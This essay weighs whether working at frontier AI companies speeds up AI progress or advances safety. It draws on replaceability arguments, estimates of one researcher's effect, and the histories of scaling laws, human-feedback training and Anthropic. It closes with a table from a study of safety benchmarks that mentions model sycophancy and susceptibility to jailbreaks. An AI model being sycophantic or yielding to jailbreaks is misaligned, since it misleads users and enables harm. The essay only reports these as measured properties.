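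The counts leave out the stars' own papers, so they don't show that anyone replaced what the stars would have written. The scientists who did the study also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, with its huge shared equipment. Frontier AI research is more like particle physics than the life sciences, because an outsider with a new idea about a company's largest model can't test it without the company's permission. If the pattern holds for alignment, the loss of a leading researcher would shrink her research programme and make room for others, perhaps better ones. But the newcomers in the life sciences needed five years to fill the gap, which is a long time for anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

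### Why 80,000 Hours came to distrust the argument

80,000 Hours helped popularise replaceability and later apologised for how it had done so. In its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact is usually near zero, and had used this to partly defend taking harmful jobs. He feared that the same reasoning had discouraged people from joining valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

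Todd still thought that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but saw no reason to think it negligible. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the next candidate may be much worse, and whoever would otherwise have been hired can do something useful elsewhere. Even if a person's true impact is half of what it appears to be, a job that seems to do great harm still does great harm. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Todd had estimated that one more worker in an ordinary market creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

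80,000 Hours uses similar reasoning in its guide to frontier AI companies. It argues that an offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. It also argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so one more worker would get more work done. Finally, it argues that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

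The shortage of talent is the best of these reasons. The quality of the first choice matters less than 80,000 Hours implies, at least in large applicant pools, because an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations is too small to turn a harmless job into a harmful one. The last reason is weak. Kuhn also thought hiring was too opaque to assess replaceability in most cases, but Christiano objected that this is no reason to assume that one more person taking a job means one more person doing it. Leaving the factor out assumes that nobody would replace you, which is the least likely answer for most jobs, so a rough guess of 0.5 is better.

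### A replacement with other motives

Two engineers of equal skill who join a pretraining team will do much the same work, even if only one fears a catastrophe. Their managers choose the goal, and everyone can see whether the model has improved. The fearful engineer could work slowly on purpose, but would soon get poor reviews and lose the job to someone faster.

A safety researcher's motives affect the result much more, because nobody can fully specify the work in advance or easily check it afterwards. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities has to decide how hard to look, whether an odd result deserves another week of study, and whether to object when a manager wants to release the model. A replacement who came for the salary may pass every review and still miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the second choice in the Anthropic example is as skilled as before but doesn't much care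 about catastrophe, so his work is worth 3 points instead of 8. The researcher's impact from joining then rises from −1 to 4.

Safety teams attract many applicants who do care about safety. The runner-up would then do the job nearly as well, but would also be likely to do useful safety work elsewhere if turned down. So taking the job may still help, by sending a good person to a nonprofit or government institute that would otherwise have gone without. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in a contested job, most of your impact may come from what the displaced people do instead, and they may have other priorities. If the runner-up thinks current misuse of AI matters more than extinction, taking a job to prevent extinction might mainly lead to more work on misuse.

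In a capability job, what the displaced person does next can matter more than anything else in the formula. Suppose an engineer would do 10 points of harm in a pretraining job, the company's second choice would do 9, and she would give up nonprofit work worth 5 to take it. If the second choice would otherwise write banking software, with no good or harm done, her impact is −10 + 0 + 9 − 5 = −6, and most of the loss is the nonprofit work she gave up. If he would instead join xAI and do 8 points of harm there, her impact is −10 − 8 + 9 − 5 = −14. The usual excuse, that the company would have filled the post without her, is true here, but by taking it she has added one more engineer to the industry. Because frontier AI companies recruit from much the same pool of people, the second case is probably more common.

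### Whether "someone else would do it" excuses harmful work

Even if a replacement would do the same damage, many people think it is wrong to do it yourself. The best-known argument on the other side comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argues that it is often better to take a high-paying, morally controversial job and give away much of the income than to give less from an innocuous one.

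MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and donate her salary to good causes. If she declines, someone else will take the job and emit at least as much carbon dioxide, but won't make those donations. Emissions harm everyone slightly, so the same people suffer whoever does the job. MacAskill argues that if these people were well informed, they would all ask Sophie to take it, because they might gain from her donations and would lose nothing.

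He compares this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one whom others will kill anyway. Even Williams, who used the case to criticise utilitarianism, thought that Jim should probably kill the one. He disliked how easy utilitarians made the decision look.

In some jobs, who gets hurt depends on who takes the job. A trader who speculates on wheat, for instance, will harm different people than her replacement would have. MacAskill still thinks taking such a job can be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and she does less of it than her replacement would. If she does more, the good she achieves must be much greater than the harm. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing, whatever the salary.

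Williams's second case is about George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job. Williams thought George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse, and MacAskill grants this. But MacAskill denies that the reason applies to people who have no such commitment, or whose commitment rests on a mistake about consequences. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

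The critics' main objection is that people are complicit in a wrong they knowingly help to commit, even if someone else would have taken their place. A getaway driver is guilty of taking part in a bank robbery even if the gang had a spare driver. 80,000 Hours argues similarly that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it. It adds that harmful work can damage your character and reputation, and encourage others to do the same. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good their donations do, but less responsible for the harm done at work because they share it with colleagues. It cites a Wall Street veteran who says that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could never donate enough to undo the damage, because the damage exceeds everything they ever earned.

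The hitman's rival and Jim both kill someone who would have died anyway, but only Jim saves 19 other people by doing so. So the fact that someone else would do the harm can't justify taking a job by itself. At most, it removes one objection, and the job must still make some good possible. A capability engineer who only wants the salary has no such good to offer. An engineer who plans to donate, or to use what she learns in later safety work, might have one, but she does the harm now and may never do the good. MacAskill himself warns that idealists in lucrative jobs can burn out or adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that they publicly promise to give.

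His argument suits AI well in one respect. A catastrophe from AI would threaten everyone, as carbon emissions do, so an engineer who doesn't raise the total risk isn't sacrificing one group for another. But Sophie's case depends on the company emitting no more with her than without her. A frontier AI company that would hire both her and the next good candidate doesn't meet the equivalent condition, and the people at risk would have no reason to ask her to join.

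MacAskill's real-life example of harmful work done for good reasons is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The comparison is imperfect because Schindler is a hero partly for deliberately running the factories badly, while someone who accepts a job in pretraining usually intends to be good at it.

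## How much one more researcher speeds up a company

When a good engineer joins a pretraining team, how much sooner powerful AI arrives depends on how badly the company needs engineers like her. It also depends on how much research relies on people, since experiments on large models also need computing power.

### How scarce researchers are

The leading companies hire as if they can't find enough people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic has advertised a research job at up to $850,000 a year.

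80,000 Hours is probably right that such pay and growth reflect a shortage of talent, but fast growth also makes each hire matter less. A company that triples its staff every year grows by about 0.3 per cent a day, or about three researchers a day if it has 1,000. One extra hire therefore puts it only eight hours ahead of its hiring plan. If it doubles each year instead, the lead is 13 hours.

Some of the money companies spend on hiring just moves people from one company to another. When an engineer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon did, OpenAI slows down and Anthropic speeds up, so the industry as a whole may speed up by almost nothing, even though each company would pay a great deal to employ that engineer. Hiring someone who would otherwise have worked at a safety nonprofit does speed up the industry.

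### What one person adds

Suppose that a company's computing power is fixed and that its research speed depends on the number of researchers, *L*, like this:

research speed = constant × *L*^ε

The exponent ε, the output elasticity, is the percentage by which research speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent. It is normally below 1 because researchers share the same computers and sometimes repeat each other's work.

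If a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and an elasticity of 0.5, adding one more multiplies its speed by 1.001^0.5, or about 1.0005. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that 0.05 per cent gain amounts to about 4.4 extra hours of progress. Adding someone as productive as 50 ordinary researchers multiplies the speed by 1.05^0.5, a gain of about 2.5 per cent, or nine days a year.

The 0.5 is only an assumption, but it can be checked against what companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company does its research at the lowest possible cost, the share of its budget spent on an input equals that input's elasticity. Otherwise, the company could save money by shifting spending between chips and salaries. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an elasticity of a third and a gain of 2.9 hours.

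Another check is how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times, which implies an elasticity of 0.43. The post criticises a much more cautious estimate from Anthropic, whose staff had reported being four times as productive with its model Mythos. Anthropic thought doubling progress would require staff to be roughly 40 times as productive, which implies an elasticity of 0.19. Both figures are for staff working faster. Hiring more staff should help less, because a larger team has more to coordinate.

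| Basis for the elasticity | Elasticity | One ordinary researcher among 1,000 | One researcher worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of the effect of faster staff | 0.19 | 1.6 hours a year | 3.4 days a year |
| Pay as a share of training cost | 0.33 | 2.9 hours | 6.0 days |
| Redwood Research's guess | 0.43 | 3.8 hours | 7.8 days |
| Assumption in the example | 0.50 | 4.4 hours | 9.0 days |

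All of these figures may be too high for progress as a whole, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold. On those estimates, algorithms account for about 40 per cent of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. A researcher who improves only algorithms would therefore speed up overall progress by a little under two hours a year, rather than 4.4. The figure would be lower still if her arrival keeps somebody else out of the field.

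High salaries are compatible with such small effects. Suppose that each of the 1,000 researchers costs $850,000 a year and that pay is a third of the research budget, which is then $2.55 billion. At an elasticity of a third, one more researcher adds 0.033 per cent, a gain worth $850,000, which is what the researcher costs.

A high salary mostly shows that the company is spending a huge amount on research and thinks a little more would be good for business. It isn't evidence that hiring one more researcher will make powerful AI arrive much sooner. A company may also pay extra to keep a researcher from joining a rival, or because her reputation attracts other recruits. Large pay differences within a research team are better evidence of how much one person contributes. If a company pays one researcher ten times as much as a teammate, it probably thinks she does far more than one person's work,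 though it may be wrong.

### Whether computing power can replace people

The elasticity could change a lot as companies buy more chips. If computing power can easily replace researchers, they matter less as chips get cheaper. If every experiment needs both a researcher's attention and a large block of computing time, whichever is scarcer limits how fast research goes.

Economists measure how easily companies can substitute computing power for workers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise computing power per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, workers and computing power are good substitutes. If it is zero, each is useless without the other, like lorries and drivers.

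Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline equation is

ln(research computing power / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing)

They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and data on chip rental prices and the computing power used for training from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means computing power is a very good substitute for people.

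Their other version assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, so each test costs more as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw computing power with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that people and large experiments can't substitute for each other.

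The same price history can suggest that computing replaces researchers or that it doesn't, depending on which price is used. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace people. But a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

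I would trust neither number very far, but the second has the worse problem.

 

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of the trade-off between researchers and experiments could be badly wrong because the number of experiments doesn't vary in their data.

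The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. An error in the ratio could distort both results if its size changed over time, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

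The baseline estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from above 1 to below it (2.58 to 0.89). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a more general difficulty. Software progress and computing power grew together, so estimates from past data can attribute the effects of one to the other.

The dispute over σ matters less for a single hire than it seems to. In either version of the model, a 1 per cent increase in researchers speeds up research by between 0 and 1 per cent. One more ordinary researcher among 1,000 therefore adds at most 8.8 hours of progress a year, and that much only if people are the sole constraint. The value of σ matters far more for estimating what a million AI researchers would do.

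Recent events at OpenAI suggest that computing power is the tighter constraint there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Over the next week, the affected kind of training used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though these may have been less valuable. When experiments are already waiting for chips, a company gains more from a person who chooses better experiments than from one who proposes more.

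### One author among 6,000

The adviser in 80,000 Hours' survey who broadly favoured joining used a much larger denominator. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by about 0.017 per cent. The adviser thought the benefits of having a safety-minded person learn the field and shape its norms were likely to be much larger.

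Most of those authors were not building frontier models, however, so the relevant group is smaller. Someone who joins a company with 1,000 researchers enlarges that group by 0.1 per cent, six times what the adviser's figure implies. A few people may also produce much of the progress, as one of the stricter experts argued. If 60 of the 6,000 authors produced half of it, each of them would contribute 0.83 per cent, and each of the others less than 0.01 per cent. The average of 0.017 per cent would then be about twice an ordinary author's contribution and a fiftieth of a top author's.

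A candidate with an offer from a pretraining team is more likely than a random author to be a star, but most successful candidates still aren't stars. Talent may also be less concentrated than progress, because a small team with most of a company's chips will make most of its discoveries, and it keeps those chips if one member leaves. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* allows that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, counting a star as 50 ordinary researchers understates what she adds.

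The adviser is right that one ordinary hire barely changes a company's pace. But that argument can't justify general advice to join, and the adviser said it doesn't apply to big actors such as funders. At an elasticity of 0.5, a career organisation that sends 100 ordinary researchers to a company of 1,000 speeds it up by 4.9 per cent, or nearly 18 days a year.

### When AI systems do much of the research

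These examples count only human researchers, but AI systems do a growing share of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Each user in the top tenth used more than $7,000 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $1.75 million, about twice the highest salary in Anthropic's advertisement.

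If each agent were as good as a person, 1,000 researchers with 3.1 agents each would amount to 4,100 workers. A new researcher without agents would then speed up the company by about one hour a year instead of 4.4. If she also directed 3.1 agents, she would enlarge the workforce by a thousandth, and the gain would again be 4.4 hours. The second case seems more realistic because agents still need direction. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. But if the company has a fixed supply of computing power, her agents would take some of it from her colleagues' agents.

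Researchers disagree about how much the agents help them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If agents double everyone's output, including the newcomer's, her proportional effect stays the same.

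When AI progress is faster, one more researcher has less time in which to speed it up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. If powerful AI was ten years away at the old pace, a researcher who sped up progress by 0.05 per cent would have brought it forward by 44 hours. At twice that pace, it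 would be five years away and she would bring it forward by 22 hours.

The kind of work a company needs from a researcher may be changing more than the number of hours it needs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose experiments and interpret the results as well as experts do. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on topics such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model and expert, carried it out. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for judging the models.

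The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', had doubled only every 14.6 months.

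None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but the experts invented nothing new either. Tasks this short may not reward invention. The models probably benefit more from the clean, quick scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs.

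*TasteVal* gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would have picked a good one. Other work from 2026 suggests that models are weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a model with better ideas than theirs would also score badly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study of political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed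 better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

If this pattern holds inside the companies, an engineer who mainly writes code and tunes experiments now adds less than the simple model implies, because AI systems do much of her job at a fraction of the cost. A research lead who decides what the agents should work on may add more than before. For someone worried about acceleration, a junior capability job has therefore become somewhat less harmful and a senior one more harmful.

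If the pace of AI progress depends only on how good the models already are, a company that is 4.4 hours ahead today will reach every later stage 4.4 hours early. Even as better AI helps to build better AI, the lead doesn't grow in hours, although each hour comes to contain more progress. If the pace also depends on chips that arrive on a schedule of their own, the lead shrinks.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

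Some people argue that speeding up AI today could even make things safer. The world keeps building chips, so the longer researchers take to discover how to make transformative AI, the more computing power will be available when they do, and progress could then be very sudden. 80,000 Hours lists this stock of computing power, known as a hardware overhang, among the reasons why bringing AI forward isn't simply the same as losing time for safety work.

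Suppose that the world's computing power for AI triples every year. If the crucial discovery comes a year later, companies can apply three times as much computing power to it on the first day. They might pass in weeks through stages that would otherwise have taken many months, leaving little time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey similarly argued that spending more on large models now leaves less room for a sudden rise in spending later, and could give the world longer with systems just short of AGI.

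For one hire, the benefit is as small as the harm. A delay of 4.4 hours lets computing power grow by an extra 0.055 per cent, so an engineer who prevents that delay prevents almost no overhang. Preventing overhang could offset some of the harm she does, but the effect would need to be very strong to outweigh it.

It also assumes that the supply of chips grows independently of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. An engineer who improves the models may therefore increase the future supply of computing power instead of using it up early. OpenAI's queue of experiments suggests that its chips are not idle now, although a company could still move chips from serving customers to research after a breakthrough.

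The effect also depends on the kind of capability work. A larger training run uses chips that might otherwise have contributed to a later jump in capabilities, while more efficient training could make that jump larger because each existing chip can do more.

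## How safety work can add to capability

A person who joins a safety team to avoid speeding up AI may speed it up anyway, because a model that behaves well is easier to sell. Safety-minded staff sometimes do capability research themselves because they want the strongest models to study. Their presence also makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit and sell. If they fall out with its leaders, they may leave and start a competitor. People who feared an AI catastrophe did all of this at OpenAI or after leaving it, and some critics conclude that they mainly made AI stronger.

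### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, oversaw safety teams at OpenAI in the late 2010s. He wanted to study a model that could hold a real conversation about human values, but OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, was far too weak. So he worked with its creator, Alec Radford, on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei then argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, because a big lead would give it time to make them safe before less careful companies caught up.

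In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and several colleagues published what they called scaling laws. These four later helped to found Anthropic. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as the model grows:

loss = constant × *N*^−α

Here *N* is the number of parameters and α is a small positive number, so every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same proportion. Similar laws hold for training data and computing power, and some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude (Canale, 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*). A company could now estimate what a much larger training run would achieve before paying for it, and its competitors could do the same because the paper was public.

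GPT-3 followed within months, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Some colleagues had wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Brown was the GPT-3 paper's first author, and Benjamin Mann, another future founder of Anthropic, was its second. OpenAI began selling access in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had intended.

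Rivals' models were not far behind GPT-3 in size. A company whose largest model was a tenth the size of GPT-3, and which enlarged its models fivefold a year, would have caught up in 17 months. Google could have afforded to go faster, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, but its leaders weren't convinced that a much larger model was worth building. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but the company agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed it. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their own researchers. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders were among the first to believe that more computing power would keep improving models almost without end.

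Without Amodei's circle, OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 anyway, perhaps six months to two years later. Radford had already shown that the approach was promising, Ilya Sutskever also wanted to scale up transformers, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Powerful AI would have been delayed by less than that, because later steps also had to wait for chips and money. Some critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may be right, but it is an estimate of the whole company's effect, and the safety-minded staff were responsible for only part of it.

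Even a one-month delay would be about 170 times as long as the 4.4 hours that an ordinary researcher at a company of 1,000 adds in a year. Amodei had such a large effect because he helped decide how OpenAI used its chips, which a newcomer to a safety team doesn't do.

### Learning from human feedback

GPT-3 was capability research by people who cared about safety. Training with human feedback is harder to classify, because Paul Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI developed it as a safety method. In June 2017, he, Amodei, Brown, Jan Leike and others described an experiment in which people watched pairs of short clips of a computer-controlled agent and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent practised until that model rated its behaviour highly. The agent learned to play Atari games and perform simulated robot movements, although people judged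 less than 1 per cent of what it did. The method meant that researchers didn't have to write a formula for good behaviour, which is difficult for a backflip and impractical for a quality like honesty.

Christiano expected the method to run into trouble eventually, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. He wanted a basic version that worked, so that researchers could see how it failed and build something better.

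OpenAI's alignment team later applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, responding to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 further to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

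People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often on tasks such as summarising (21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3). It gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased.

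The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, on the sort of requests that OpenAI's customers made, although it didn't know more. It was also less than a hundredth of the size, which made it much cheaper to run. The training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, but the team removed most of it by mixing in some of the original training. The safety team's work therefore made GPT-3 both more truthful and a far better product.

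### Christiano's estimate and the replies

Early in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made human feedback famous, Christiano defended his work on it. He guessed that his work on feedback and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him in the top 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days. That is about six times the speed-up an ordinary researcher at a company of 1,000 would add in the same period.

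Christiano thought the harm was small for several reasons. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as training it with human feedback, and companies would have adopted human feedback themselves once it made money. He also thought slower progress then would have made later progress more abrupt, cancelling most of the benefit of a delay.

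Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was astonished that anyone could call human feedback commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He considered human feedback the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had brought an extra $10 billion into AI. Christiano attributed the success mostly to the free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

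Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka's $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of what he thought the world invested in AI in a year, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI and thought Google and Microsoft would race each other.

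They still disagreed about how much of this to blame on human feedback. Habryka blamed it for at least half, or four to eight weeks. If the right share is a tenth, which is closer to Christiano's view, his own range shrinks to one to three days.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot at first looked like a test of whether a chatbot needs training on human feedback to be commercially viable. Microsoft seems to have released it in February 2023 without that training, and it behaved so badly that Habryka thought it wasn't viable. But it also repeated itself in ways that some older models without that training didn't, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

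It is also unclear who else would have developed the method. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and that apart from Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff, no other company pursuing capabilities had set up the same kind of training. This is a fair point against Christiano, but companies that were slow to start might still have moved quickly once they saw a profit in the method.

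If others would soon have developed training with human feedback, both the benefit and the harm of Christiano's work were smaller. He answered that having a basic method early still lets researchers start on the next problem sooner. But the objection he found most compelling was that this head start had been of little use. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to work on fairly small models. They needed models about 100 times larger, so researchers could have waited.

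Christiano also thought that critics were focusing on the wrong work. He thought the stronger argument that safety-minded people did harm at OpenAI was that they helped train large language models. The history of GPT-3 supports this view. Human feedback made an existing model easier to use, while the scaling laws showed every company how to build a stronger one.

### A rival founded on safety

Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021. Its reputation for safety was valuable from the start. Wealthy people close to the AI safety movement invested early, and prominent members of the movement encouraged engineers to apply. When Fortune asked Amodei in 2023 what made Anthropic's model Claude different from its rivals, he began with safety and controllability. It is hard to know how many employees or customers Anthropic gained through its safety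 reputation, but those early investors probably would not have funded an ordinary company building large models.

Anthropic showed some restraint in 2022, when Amodei held back the first Claude. The company had about 50 employees when it finished training the model that summer, and the model could have made it rich and famous, Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME. Amodei later said that a release might have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic had lost its lead in the market by waiting, according to NDTV.

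Anthropic didn't prevent the race by holding back its chatbot. According to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, rumours of the chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. OpenAI's managers had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4, but Altman now told staff to get one ready as quickly as they could. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If this account is right, Anthropic brought the chatbot boom forward by about four months without releasing anything.

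Rivalry may not have been the only reason. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer, OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in favour of more specialised tools, then revived it the previous November when those tools failed to catch on inside the company. The article doesn't credit Anthropic, but both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have revived a shelved chatbot within two weeks of hearing about a rival's.

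Other companies were close behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "in a different world" his company would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later (Fortune, 2025). So Anthropic can't have brought the first popular chatbot forward by much more than a few months. The effect on powerful AI was even smaller, because most of the research would have continued without the publicity.

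The competition that followed probably mattered more. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati report in The Information that OpenAI's leaders were shocked when their internal tests showed Anthropic's model ahead at programming. Each company now has a strong reason to match what the other does, which neither would have if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI.

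If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it would have benefited from their work. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers in 2021, which may have slowed it down for a while. But Anthropic then attracted its own investment and staff, and by 2026 it was a serious rival. Founding Anthropic almost certainly sped up AI overall. Defenders of the decision can point to its safety research and to the safety framework that other companies seem to have imitated, but those benefits would have to outweigh an acceleration that has lasted for years.

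### Whether safer models are just stronger models

These cases concern a few unusually influential people. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the tests that the whole field uses to measure progress on safety. They suspected that many models score better on these tests simply because they are more capable, which would let a company present a more capable model as a safer one.

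They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones.

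| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
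| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

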